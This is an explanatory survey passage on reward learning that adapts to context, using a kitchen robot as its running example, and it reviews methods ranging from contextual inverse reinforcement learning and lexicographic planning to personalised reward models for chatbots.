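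The other way is to see whether the effect of heat carries over when the weights change. Suppose a calm cook's answers fit the reward above. As before, the far route is 0.6 higher on stove distance and 0.4 lower on efficiency. One evening the cook is in a hurry. The engineers ask about various routes with the stove at full heat, and estimate new weights of 5 on the stove feature and 6 on efficiency. If heat still acts as it did before, the gap between the far and near routes is now:

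R(far) − R(near) = 5 × 0.6 × heat − 6 × 0.4 = 3 × heat − 2.4

At full heat the gap is 0.6, so the cook should pick the far route 65% of the time. At half heat the gap is −0.9, so the predicted rate is 29%, although the engineers did not ask the hurried cook any questions at half heat. If hurry makes the cook ignore the stove until it is very hot, the stove feature would add nothing at half heat, and the cook would pick the far route only 8% of the time. Enough answers at half heat would distinguish 29% from 8%.

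Forsey-Smerek and colleagues varied the weights in their simulations, but they designed the simulations so that heat had the same effect under every set of weights. The simulations therefore couldn't reveal whether being in a hurry changes the effect of heat for some people.

A failed prediction would still have several possible explanations. Jacobs explains that because preferences can't be observed directly, researchers can only test their stability and consistency together. If the hurried cook picks the far route 8% of the time, heat may have a different effect under time pressure, the cook may have been careless, the formula may be wrong, or the cook's outlook may have changed permanently. Field data are also hard to interpret. According to Jacobs, records of what people buy over time rarely contradict the standard theory, while laboratory experiments often do. One reason may be that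 incomes in those records mostly rose, leaving few opportunities to observe a contradiction.

### An emergency

Suppose a guest is having a severe allergic reaction, and the robot has to fetch an adrenaline injector from the other side of a hot stove. The owner has always insisted that it keep far from the stove, but now tells it to take the quicker route close by. The owner seems to have stopped putting safety before speed.

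Another explanation is that the owner's values haven't changed. Suppose a ruined gripper is a loss of 10 and a death is a loss of 1,000, in arbitrary units. The near route has a 30% chance of ruining the gripper, so its expected loss is 3. The far route takes 20 seconds longer, an inconvenience that counts as a loss of 1. In the emergency, those 20 seconds also lower the guest's chance of survival by one percentage point, which adds an expected loss of 10.

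| Situation | Cost of near route | Cost of far route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 3 | 1 | Far |
| Emergency | 3 | 1 + 10 = 11 | Near |

Both explanations are correct, but for different sets of reward features. If the reward contains only stove distance and efficiency, the trade-off between them has reversed, but if it also contains survival, the trade-offs are constant and the facts have changed.

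Asking about one feature at a time helps to locate the change. The owner would presumably still say that the far route does better on stove distance, because the gripper is just as likely to burn. The near route is still 20 seconds quicker. The emergency changes how much those 20 seconds matter, so a robot with fixed weights would need a calibrated efficiency feature that takes the emergency into account.

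Even that would not be enough for some owners. Suppose a very cautious person gives stove distance a weight of 10 and efficiency a weight of 2. If the far route scores 0.6 higher on the stove feature, that adds 6 to its reward. Calibrated features stay between 0 and 1, so the near route's advantage in efficiency can never add more than 2. The robot would take the far route however urgent the errand. To choose the near route, it would need either a separate survival feature with a large weight or new weights. Some planners simply reorder their objectives when the context calls for it.

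The survival explanation can also be tested, which counts in its favour. With these costs, the owner should accept the near route only if the delay lowers the chance of survival by more than 0.2 percentage points. If the delay lowers it by 0.1 points, the far route costs 2 and is still better. If the owner also sends the arm past the stove because dinner is late, something other than survival is influencing the choice.

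Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, built a simulated agent with this two-level structure. The agent explores a grid with three competing objectives: energy, safety and achievement. One part of the program can act on any weighting of these objectives. Another part chooses the weights based on the current situation, and is rewarded in training only for long-term survival. The agent learned to switch priorities, for instance by seeking energy early on and turning to achievement once it could no longer replenish its energy. It survived better than agents with any of the fixed weights tested.

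In this agent, a constant higher goal produces changing lower priorities, and holding those priorities fixed makes the agent perform worse. But we know the higher goal is constant only because Liu and colleagues built it into the agent. For the owner of a kitchen robot, we would have to infer the higher goal from the owner's choices.

### When stability can no longer be refuted

We can repeat the step from safety to survival. If the owner refuses to risk the gripper even in an emergency, perhaps they doubt that the injector will work. If they risk it for a late dinner, perhaps they value hospitality. Eventually we reach a preference such as "the owner wants whatever is best in the circumstances", which no choice could contradict and which doesn't help the robot choose a route.

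Jacobs argues that a stable preference, if complex enough, can account for any sequence of choices after the fact. When behaviour changes, economists can look for something else that changed at the same time and add it to the utility function. If they find nothing suitable, they can suppose that an unobserved factor changed. Jacobs gives the skill in Stigler and Becker's theory as a prime example. Jacobs concludes that, strictly speaking, whether preferences are stable is "a matter of definition".

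Machine learning makes it easy to explain away an apparent change in preferences this way. A calibrated feature takes the whole state as an input, so a large enough network could fit nearly any log of past choices with constant feature weights, especially if the state included the date. A good fit would therefore not be evidence that the owner's priorities had stayed the same.

Saying that preferences changed can be just as uninformative as saying they stayed fixed. Jacobs reports an objection by Robert Michael and Gary Becker that, without a theory of how preferences form, a change in them can explain any observation and adds no insight. For either description to be informative, engineers have to write down the features, their weights and the circumstances that may affect each feature in advance, then count how many of the owner's next choices they predict correctly. If they have to add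 a new circumstance after every surprise, keeping the weights fixed doesn't reduce the number of questions the owner has to answer.

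## What other methods let a learned reward adapt?

With calibrated features, a person's weights stay fixed and the features change with the context. In other methods, something other than the features changes. That choice affects what engineers must supply in advance and what the robot does in a context unlike any it has encountered.

| Method | What stays fixed | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated features | The weights | The features, with the context |
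| Contextual inverse reinforcement learning | A map from contexts to weights | The weights, with the context |
| Contextual lexicographic planning | A ranking of objectives for each context | Which ranking applies |
| Context-continuous preference learning | How quickly preferences can shift as the context does | The value of every option, with the context |
| In-context reward adaptation | A trained network | The weights, with the type of person |
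| Shared reward features | The features | The weights, with the person |

### A map from contexts to weights

Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, gave an early method for learning how weights depend on context. They describe a context as a list of numbers and learn a table, W, with a row for each of those numbers and a column for each feature. Multiplying the list by the table gives the weights:

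weights = context × W

In the kitchen, the context could be the pair (1 − h, h), where h is the heat of the stove. Suppose the learned table is:

| | Stove distance | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0 | 5 |
| Hot | 5 | 5 |

At full heat, both weights are 5. At half heat, the weight on stove distance is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. This is the earlier formula with distance × heat, written another way.

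The training data are demonstrations by an expert. The program picks a context, plans the best behaviour under its current weights, and totals each feature over that behaviour. It then compares these totals with the expert's and adjusts W. Suppose the stove is fully hot and the expert takes the far route, but the program's current weights give the near route a higher reward. The far route has 0.6 more stove distance and 0.4 less efficiency. With a step size of 1, the program raises the hot row's weight on distance by 0.6 and lowers its weight on efficiency by 0.4. The cold row stays the same because the cold entry in this context is 0. At half heat, each row would change by half these amounts.

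*Zero-shot transfer* means acting well in a context for which there were no demonstrations. A robot that has learned from cold stoves and fully hot ones can get the weights for half heat from the table. It still has to plan a route, which can be slow, so Belogolovsky and colleagues let it reuse plans from earlier contexts. If actions lead to the same places in every context, the robot can score each stored plan under the new weights and take the action that scores highest under any of those plans. They proved a limit on the resulting loss. For example, if every number in the new context is within 0.1 of its value in some known context, the robot loses at most a tenth of the range of total reward that the formula allows.

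That guarantee assumes the table is right, but the table is unlikely to be right about hot stoves if every demonstration took place beside a cold one. The theory also treats every context as a mixture of a few basic ones, so it doesn't cover a kitchen fire unless fire is one of them.

Unlike calibrated features, the table can reverse a person's priorities. In one of the paper's driving simulations, an ambulance may leave the road to save time, while a bus avoids collisions and stays on the road.

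The researchers also tried making the context part of the state and using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. On a grid with 12 squares, each step of that method took longer as the number of contexts grew, while the time needed to update the map stayed the same. Another version of their own method asks for a demonstration only when the robot performs badly. It tracks which tables could still be correct, and each demonstration rules out about half of them. However, an expert has to watch the robot constantly, and in the driving simulation this version needed more demonstrations than the gradual adjustments did.

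Their most realistic test used hospital records of 14,591 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening condition caused by infection. The context was seven facts about the patient, including age, weight and whether they were on a ventilator at the start. The state came from measurements that changed over time, such as blood pressure. For each four-hour period, the program had to predict which of five dose ranges the clinicians chose for vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

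| Method | Agreement with clinicians on unseen patients |
|---|---|
| Neural network mapping context to weights | 83.7% |
| Table W | 45.2% |
| Copying actions directly, without a reward | 73.1% |

The proofs cover the table, which did worst by a wide margin. The theory's assumption that priorities vary linearly with age and weight apparently doesn't hold for real clinicians. The neural network did well, but it has no guarantee for new contexts.

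Belogolovsky and colleagues take the method's accuracy as a sign that physicians adapt treatment to the patient. That is plausible, but they did not run the method without the seven facts, so it is unclear how much the context contributed. Two earlier methods had reached about 80% on a similar dataset. Agreement with clinicians also does not measure benefit to patients. In a simulator built from hospital records, the learned rewards led to nearly optimal treatment even though the program often chose different actions from the simulated expert.

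The method requires a list of features, a numerical description of the context, and a model that predicts the effects of actions. In the hospital test, this model was estimated from the records.

### Weights chosen by a language model

Sethuraman and colleagues replace the learned map with language models and rules that people state in words. They trained one motion controller for their robot to work with any weights on four objectives: a short route, distance from obstacles, distance from people, and speed. When a user says what they want, a language model turns the request into a rule with conditions, such as the type of room or the lighting. Another language model takes the stored rules and a description of the current scene, and outputs a weight between 0 and 1 for each objective.

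On 27 test scenes, the best of four language models produced weights that differed from hand-set ones by 0.10 on average, and the worst by 0.44. In a separate study, 24 people rated the interpretability of rules that two of the models had written from their requests. The average ratings were 6.35 and 6.08 on a seven-point scale. The participants did not see a robot act on the rules.

Separate trials did test a real robot's behaviour, with five runs for each setting. When the researchers asked the robot to stay away from people, its average distance from them rose from 1.01 to 1.25 metres in an office, from 1.42 to 2.01 in a home kitchen, and from 0.94 to 1.23 in a supermarket. With a preference for efficiency in the kitchen, the robot took a path about 9% shorter than usual, but its average speed also fell from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second, so the trip took more than twice as long.

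The system is also slow to respond to a change of context. Describing the scene took 9.6 seconds on average, and choosing the weights took another 3.3. In the office, the robot normally covered its 2.8-metre path in about 12 seconds. If somebody switched on a burner halfway through the trip, the robot would finish before the new weights were ready. In the meantime, the controller still avoids collisions, but it uses the old priorities.

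A language model will produce weights for any scene, including one that no rule anticipated, but those weights may not be sensible. The vision model the researchers chose identified the room correctly in 98.6% of test images but found only 53.6% of the objects. The list of objectives is also fixed, so the robot can keep further from a hot stove as an obstacle, but no rule can make it treat heat as a separate objective.

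### Priorities in a different order

With a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one feature makes up for a loss on another, unless the features' values are limited. Those limits caused the problem in the earlier emergency, where no possible gain in efficiency could outweigh a cautious owner's weight on stove distance. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) ranks the objectives instead of weighting them. A *lexicographic* ranking works like alphabetical order. The planner compares options on the top objective and uses the next one only to break ties.

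Their example is a semi-autonomous car with three objectives: short travel time, pedestrian safety, and avoiding uneven road surfaces. Pedestrian safety comes first in a busy urban area, and travel time comes first on a highway. In a construction zone, the car should avoid uneven surfaces first, then protect pedestrians, then save time. Each context's ranking is fixed, and the car switches rankings when the context changes. Some places fit two contexts, such as an urban street with a broken surface, so the engineers also rank the contexts.

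Reordering solves the owner's problem, because a robot that ranks speed first in an emergency will pass the stove no matter how much weight the owner usually gives to avoiding it. But a strict ranking allows no compromise. If speed ranks above smoothness on the highway, a route that saves one second beats a much smoother one.

#### Merging the plans

The planner first computes a complete plan for each context (urban, highway or construction zone) as if that context covered the whole city. It then merges the plans so that at each place the car follows the plan for the context it is in.

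Merging the plans can trap the car in a loop. Suppose the quickest route from the highway runs through a construction zone. The highway plan sends the car into the zone because it ranks time first. The construction plan then sends it back out, to get off the uneven surface by the shortest way. The car re-enters the zone, and the cycle repeats. Each plan would reach the destination if its own ranking applied everywhere.

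To find such loops, Rustagi and colleagues give the destination a value of 1 and every other place a value of 0, then pass the value backwards along the merged plan's moves. Any place still at 0 at the end has no path to the destination.

To repair a loop, the planner keeps the actions of the higher-ranked contexts and recalculates the lowest-ranked plan involved. If construction zones rank above highways, it recalculates the highway plan with the construction plan's actions fixed. Entering the zone would only lead back to the highway, so the new plan takes a different route. If a loop remains, the planner also recalculates the plan for the next context up the ranking. The researchers proved that this procedure finds a plan without dead ends whenever one exists.

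#### Working out which context applies

The planner also needs a map of which context applies where. If nobody has supplied one, it can infer the map from an expert's journeys. Suppose the expert takes a slow detour round some potholes. If only the construction plan calls for that detour, that stretch of road is probably a construction zone. If the expert drives straight on and all three plans call for that, the action doesn't help identify the context.

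The calculation uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each context from the evidence. A context remains possible at a place only if its plan matches the expert's action and its rewards match the ones observed there. If several contexts are equally probable, the planner chooses the highest-ranked one. Where the expert never drove, the planner can use only the rewards and its own plans.

The experiments used three other simulated problems: an underwater robot collecting samples, a warehouse delivery robot, and a taxi. Each problem had three contexts. The inferred maps came from ten journeys by a simulated expert. The figures are the percentage of trials in which the robot reached its goal.

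| Method | Underwater robot | Warehouse robot | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier neural network with weights that vary by context | 62.4% | 94.1% | 98.6% |
| Merged plans, no repair | 88.4% | 83.0% | 95.2% |
| Merged and repaired, context map known | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Merged and repaired, context map inferred | 97.2% | 96.4% | 62.8% |

When methods were compared by their worst-served objective, this one also did best in all three problems with a known map. With an inferred map, the taxi did much worse, even with the repair, than it did with a correct map and no repair, and its results varied widely. The repaired plans contained no dead ends, so loops were not the cause. Rustagi and colleagues blame mistaken contexts, which give the taxi both the wrong ranking and the wrong rewards. In a mock warehouse, a real robot performed well with the repair, using either kind of map, but failed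 to reach its goal without the repair.

This method learns much less than the others here. Engineers must supply the contexts, the ranking and rewards for each one, a ranking of the contexts, and a model of where actions lead. Only the map can be learned. If the car came to a flooded street, it would have to treat the street as urban, highway or construction zone, and the taxi's results suggest how harmful a wrong label can be.

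### Letting similar contexts share answers

If a person has said how close the arm may come to a stove at half heat, their answer should also help predict how close it may come when the stove is slightly hotter. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, build this idea into a model and test when it holds. An exoskeleton is a motorised frame that supports a person's movements. Wearers prefer different settings at different walking speeds, and they have to try each setting before judging it, so every answer takes time and effort.

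Their model is a *Gaussian process*, which estimates an unknown function by assuming that similar inputs have similar values. It treats two contexts as related to this degree:

similarity = e^(−½ × (difference / length scale)²)

The length scale determines how quickly the similarity between two contexts falls as they get further apart. In the simulations, contexts ranged from 0 to 1 and the length scale was 0.5. Contexts 0.1 apart had a similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for contexts 0.5 apart and 0.14 for contexts 1 apart. The model multiplies this similarity by a corresponding one for the exoskeleton's settings, so an answer counts most for similar settings in similar contexts.

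Baek and colleagues compared this approach with two simpler ones. *Separate* learning fits a new model in each context, using only the answers from that context. *Pooled* learning fits one model to all the answers and ignores the context.

Nine healthy adults took part. Six used an ankle exoskeleton, trying 101 settings at each of three walking speeds. Six, including three from the ankle group, used an elbow exoskeleton to lift weights, completing 26 trials in each of five combinations of load and prior exercise. After every trial, participants rated the setting as unacceptable, ambiguous or acceptable, and compared it with the previous one.

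The researchers fitted a separate reference model to everything a person had said in a given context. They then measured how closely each method could match this model from just five trials per context. They also tested how well each method predicted comparisons it had not seen. Assigning equal chances to "this one", "that one" and "no difference" would give an error of 1.10 on that test.

| Test | Separate | Pooled | Shared by similarity |
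|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle: correlation with reference | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.720 |
| Elbow: correlation with reference | 0.476 | 0.392 | 0.526 |
| Ankle: prediction error (lower is better) | 0.850 | 0.860 | 0.810 |
| Elbow: prediction error (lower is better) | 1.019 | 0.983 | 1.006 |
| Ankle: correlation, with all data from other contexts | 0.645 | 0.772 | 0.780 |
| Elbow: correlation, with all data from other contexts | 0.476 | 0.396 | 0.601 |

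Sharing by similarity beat separate learning in every row. Separate learning would have needed about eight trials per context for the ankle and six for the elbow to match the correlations that sharing reached with five. The saving is useful for the ankle but small for the elbow.

The case against pooling is weaker. On the elbow, the pooled model predicted unseen comparisons slightly better. For the ankle, pooling did about as well once the model had full data from the other walking speeds; the difference of 0.008 was well within the margin of error. So a single static reward was sometimes good enough, even though preferred settings shifted with speed. From five trials, none of the elbow models predicted much better than chance.

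The advantage of sharing by similarity over separate learning also shrank as data accumulated. After 20 trials per context it was 0.015 for the ankle, while for the elbow separate learning led by 0.016. The elbow comparison slightly favours separate learning, because the reference was itself a separate model, and these 20 trials were most of the 26 used to build it. Sharing by similarity predicted unseen comparisons better than separate learning throughout.

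To test what happens when contexts are less alike than the model assumes, Baek and colleagues simulated preferences that mixed a smoothly changing set with an unrelated set for each context. When preferences were entirely smooth, sharing raised the average correlation by 0.122 compared with learning each context separately. With an equal mixture it made no difference, and with entirely unrelated preferences it lowered the correlation by 0.123, an effect called *negative transfer*. The model was better at picking one good setting than at estimating all of them, and sharing still helped slightly with picking one when the mixture was equal.

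Engineers have to choose the context variables and the length scale in advance. In a context far from all the others, the similarity falls towards zero, so the model has almost no relevant data, but at least it doesn't make confident mistakes. Sudden changes between neighbouring contexts are more dangerous. The simulated people in the calibrated-features study cared about distance when the stove was barely warm but not when it was off. With a length scale of 0.5, heats of 0 and 0.02 have a similarity above 0.999, so this model would give almost the same answer for both.

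The human results come from recorded answers. Nobody has yet worn an exoskeleton that used this method to choose its next setting.

### Inferring a new reward from a few comparisons

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, aim to avoid retraining. They train a *transformer*, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, on comparisons from many types of people, where a type is a group with the same reward weights. When a new type appears, the network receives a few of that type's choices as input and predicts the next one without changing its internal parameters. The experiments vary who is choosing, but they don't include a change of circumstances, such as a stove heating up.

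#### Why choices alone can mislead the network

Suppose each question compares two options that differ by 1 in one feature and are otherwise identical. An answer scores +1 if the person picks the option with more of the feature, and −1 otherwise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the average score is tanh(weight / 2), where the weight is that of the feature being varied. This curve flattens as the weight grows, with values of 0.46 for a weight of 1, 0.76 for a weight of 2, and 0.96 for a weight of 4.

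The simplified transformer in the proof summarises a person's choices by averages of this sort and multiplies them by fixed numbers from training. If the people in training had weights close to 1, the right multiplier is about 1 / 0.46, or 2.16. Now take a new person with a weight of 2 on stove distance and 4 on efficiency. The network estimates weights of 1.65 and 2.09. For the two kitchen routes, the gaps are:

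true gap (far − near) = 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4

estimated gap (far − near) = 0.6 × 1.65 − 0.4 × 2.09 = +0.15

The person prefers the near route, but the network predicts the far one. More answers would not correct this, because the averages in the example are already exact.

The theorem by Sun and colleagues covers only a model with one layer of *linear attention*, a simplified form of the mechanism that transformers use to combine their inputs. They describe the result more broadly, saying that adapting from choices alone is impossible even for expressive transformers. The model in the theorem fails because it multiplies the averages by a fixed number. The choices still contain the information. Reversing the tanh curve would recover weights of 2 and 4 from the same averages, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit does this when it has enough answers.

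#### What response time adds

People tend to decide faster when one option is much better. The *drift-diffusion model* from psychology describes a decision as a point that drifts towards the better option, with random jitter, until it hits one of two boundaries. The drift is faster when the gap in reward is larger. The model implies a simple relation:

reward gap = ½ × average answer / average response time

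| Weight | Average answer | Average time (arbitrary units) | Gap recovered from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 4 |

As the average answer approaches its ceiling, the response time keeps falling, and the ratio stays proportional to the weight, so the network needs only a fixed multiplier. Sun and colleagues proved that the simplified model's error for any new type shrinks towards zero with more training examples, more of the new type's choices, and more people of the same type answering each question. The last condition matters because one person's time on one question is very noisy, and someone who stops to answer the phone would look almost indifferent.

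In a synthetic test, the researchers drew training types from two groups and new types from a third. They tried the simplified model and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The figures are the share of choices each model predicted correctly.

| Network | Choices only, familiar types | Choices only, new types | With response times, familiar types | With response times, new types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
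| Linear attention | 93.6% | 78.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| GPT-2 | 92.5% | 69.4% | 90.5% | 87.5% |

Response times greatly improved predictions for new types of user but made them slightly worse for familiar types. An engineer who expects the same types of user as in training would do better without response times. The response times were simulated from the drift-diffusion model, so we cannot tell from this test whether real decisions follow that model.

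A dataset of 42 people choosing food gives some evidence that real response times carry useful information. Each person made between 60 and 200 choices between two pairs of foods, and received one food at random from the pair they chose. The researchers set aside a few participants as a new type and trained GPT-2 on the rest. Response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5% when the model was given 16 of the new type's choices, and from 58.1% to 60.5% when it was given four. Both gains are smaller than in the synthetic test.

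The method requires known features and a reliable timer, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to collect. With a robot, the response time would also include the time spent watching its movements. The proof holds for any new set of weights if the questions vary the features as they did in training, so it covers a new kind of person but may not cover a new kind of kitchen. An engineer could treat each stove temperature as a new type, but the robot would then need new answers whenever the temperature changed.

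#### Individual weights on shared features

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use a more conventional method to adapt to a new person. They train a neural network on comparisons from many people, each labelled with who made it. The network learns features that everyone shares and separate weights for each person. For someone new, they freeze the features and fit only the weights. This resembles calibrated features, except that nobody names the features or answers questions about them one at a time. The fitting step can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best, and it uses an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, so it doesn't need response times.

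The researchers tested the method on answers from language models, with simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 properties, such as length. With ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, it predicted about 70% of their choices. Two general-purpose language models from 2024, given the same ten comparisons in their prompts, did no better than chance. The labels were essential. When the researchers learned the features without distinguishing between people and then fitted individual weights, the predictions were about as accurate as those from a single reward for everyone.

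Barreto and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the prediction error. The bound doesn't shrink to zero if the same few people answer more and more questions, and for a fixed number of answers it is lowest when each comes from a different person. By analogy, engineers who want a reward to work in new contexts should probably collect a few answers in many contexts rather than many answers in a few. The shared features still limit what the method can represent. If no one in training cared about heat, there may be no feature for it, and then no choice of weights can express a new user's concern about the stove.

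### Treating a new situation as a familiar one

A robot can also keep its reward unchanged and change how it describes what it sees. In *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), a robot learns from demonstrations to pack a paintbrush for an art class, then meets objects it has never seen. A language model compares the demonstrations with ordinary movements in the same scenes and infers what the person was trying to do, such as packing art supplies. It then decides whether each new object plays the same role as one from training, and marks irrelevant objects as distractions. For example, it treats modelling clay as a paintbrush, so the robot applies its old reward as if a paintbrush were there.

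Matching objects by appearance would have paired the paintbrush with a dish scrubber, and matching by name would have paired it with a toothbrush. Matching by purpose gave better results than either in four simulated tasks with more than 50 unseen objects. The method also worked on a real robot arm.

In a kitchen, such a robot could treat a waffle iron as a stove without asking any new questions. As implemented, though, objects either match or don't, so a barely warm iron must be treated either exactly like a stove or as unrelated to one. Amin and colleagues note that a graded version is possible. The old reward also has to suit the new situation. If all the demonstrations took place beside a cold stove, a robot that treated a hot waffle iron as a stove would move its gripper straight over it.

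## How do reward models for language models take context into account?

Which of two chatbot answers is better can depend on who is asking and why. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) gives the example of a software engineer fixing live code and a student learning programming concepts for the first time, who want different explanations. The same person may also want one kind of answer when pressed for time and another when casually exploring a topic.

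A reward model for a language model takes a prompt (the user's text) and an answer, and returns a score. Adding context requires no new sensor, because an engineer can write "the user is a nurse" in front of the prompt. But users often leave such facts out, so the people who label training data have to imagine them. Pitis and colleagues connect this ambiguity with the finding that two annotators agree on only about 65% of comparisons. Many of the annotators' judgements are non-basic in Sen's sense, since one further fact could reverse them.

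### Identify the context, then judge within it

Pitis and colleagues propose splitting the judgement into two steps. The first identifies a context, by asking for it or inferring it, and the second scores the answers for that context.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to treat a child's fever. Answer A lists drug doses by body weight, and answer B explains in plain words what to watch for and when to call a doctor. Say that A is worth 2 more than B to a nurse, and 1 less than B to a parent. As with the two routes past the stove, only the gap between the scores matters. Pitis and colleagues proved that the error in the estimated gap can't exceed the sum of two terms:

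error ≤ |true gap − estimated gap in the true context| + |estimated gap in the true context − estimated gap in the guessed context|

The first term is the error of judging in the true context, and the second is the error from picking the wrong one. The proof adds and subtracts the estimated gap in the true context, then uses the fact that the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes. If a nurse is asking, so that the true gap is 2, some possible cases are:

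| Estimated gap for a nurse | Guessed context | Estimated gap there | Judging error | Context error | Bound | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Nurse | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | Doctor | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1.5 | Parent | −1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 2.5 | Parent | −1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 |
| −1 | Parent | −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Mistaking a nurse for a doctor does little harm because the two want nearly the same answer, whereas mistaking one for a parent reverses the choice. In the fourth row, the two errors partly cancel, so the bound is larger than the actual error.

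The last row describes a reward model that gives the same scores whatever the context. Its context error, the second term, is zero because that term compares the model's own estimates with each other. All of its error therefore counts as bad judging. A small second term is a good sign only if the model responds to context.

The bound can also be stated with probabilities when the asker could be one of several people. If 30% of askers are nurses and the rest are parents, the average gap is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1, so B is slightly better. A model that estimates the gap correctly in both contexts but puts the share of nurses at 50% gets 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and picks A. The context error is the error in each group's share times the size of that group's estimated gap, summed over the groups. Here it is 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, which equals the distance from −0.1 to 0.5.

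Because the contexts are explicit, engineers can choose how to combine them, for example by average worth, as here. Ordinary training on pooled answers is limited to the Borda count. Engineers still need to know how large each gap in worth is, and comparisons made within one context don't show this any better than other comparisons do.

The approach also doesn't settle how detailed a context should be. With no context, the only difficulty is judging the answers. If the context could be "the preferred answer is A", judging would be trivial, but guessing the context would be as hard as finding the answer. Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off between these extremes. They also suspect that there are fewer contexts than possible answers. If so, it might be more useful for annotators to write down contexts than to rank more answers.

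### Pairs of judgements that reverse

In 2024, few public datasets could test whether a reward model used context, because the preferred answer was usually better with or without it. Pitis and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to generate over 20,000 preference judgements, arranged in pairs. The two judgements in a pair share a prompt and two answers, but their contexts differ in a way that reverses the preference. One prompt is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An answer about vitamins and the history of the dish is better for a student's nutrition project, but one about restaurant sales is better for a student entering a business competition.

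The context was either a one-sentence criterion or a longer scenario from which the reader has to work out what matters. The researchers fine-tuned a small reward model on about 34,000 examples, mostly of this kind, and tested it on prompts it had not seen.

| Judge | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reward model before fine-tuning | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Small reward model after fine-tuning | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
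| Llama 3 Instruct, 70 billion parameters | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| People, on 100 samples | – | 97% | 95% |

Without context, every model's accuracy was close to 50%, as the design of the data requires. The fine-tuned model had an advantage because its training data came from the same generator as the test data. A fairer test used another team's dataset, in which the contexts were written as instructions to a chatbot. On that dataset, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7%, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 64.0%.

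Models that did well with sensible contexts could still ignore blunt ones. In another test, the researchers told each model that they were looking for bad examples and that it should rate poor answers higher. A model that followed this instruction fully would reverse all its choices. On one dataset, GPT-4 Turbo normally agreed with the labels 85.4% of the time, so complete reversal would have lowered its agreement to 14.6%, but it fell only to 30.9%. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 Instruct barely changed, going from 88.3% to 86.5%, while the fine-tuned model went from 91.3% to 29.3%. On a second dataset, of choices by real chatbot users, the fine-tuned model fell only from 77.2% to 51.8%, when complete reversal would have given 22.8%.

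The same users' choices give the best indication of which step is harder. Nobody had recorded why these people preferred one answer, so GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two answers. This raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which answer the person had picked, the context it wrote raised accuracy to 90.9%. Some of that gain must come from contexts that revealed the choice, but the difference still suggests that finding the right context was the main obstacle with real users.

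Pitis and colleagues also tried inferring one lasting context for each person. They wrote five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose answers as each user would. They then had GPT-4 Turbo write a new profile from a few of each user's choices, and gave that profile to the fine-tuned reward model.

| Context given to the reward model | Average accuracy over five users |
|---|---|
| None | 52.8% |
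| Profile inferred from 2 comparisons | 63.7% |
| Profile inferred from 8 comparisons | 69.6% |
| Profile inferred from 32 comparisons | 76.2% |
| True profile | 80.3% |

For one user whose preferences conflicted with the model's defaults, accuracy rose from 31.3% with no profile to 76.4% with 32 comparisons. For another, it rose only from 53.0% to 60.5%, and even with the true profile it was only 67.2%. In-context reward adaptation also works from a few choices, but a profile has the advantage that the user can read and correct it.

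GPT-4 Turbo generated the contexts, the answers and the users, mostly in English and with a single question per conversation. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that such preferences may not match those of real people. To avoid ambiguous labels, they made the pairs easy to judge once the context was known, so we can infer little from the 98.5% figure about cases where a context gives reasons to prefer either answer.

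### Whether newer models use the context they receive

Standard tests of reward models long made little use of context. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) notes that the main tests rely on general standards of quality, such as correctness, and overlook preferences that depend on the user's situation. Models that do well on these tests do not do correspondingly well on matters of taste. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) compared seven reward models that scored between 59.0% and 84.1% on a standard test. On everyday subjective tasks with no stated criteria, all seven scored between 60.0% and 68.7%. Earlier research had found that people agree with each other on only 70% to 80% of such judgements, so even a better model could not have scored much higher without more information.

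The obvious remedy is to show the reward model some of the user's earlier choices. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models given such a history learn from it what the user likes. The test swapped the labels in the history, so that every chosen answer appeared as rejected and every rejected answer as chosen. The swapped history describes a person with the opposite tastes, yet the models did not change 85.95% of the predictions that they had originally got right.

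The models did make some use of the history. On one dataset, including it raised one model's accuracy on its training examples from 48.44% to 97.06%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before, rather than on which answers the user had preferred. Some predictions should stay the same after the swap, since a person with unusual tastes may still prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, but that can hardly explain why six in seven did.

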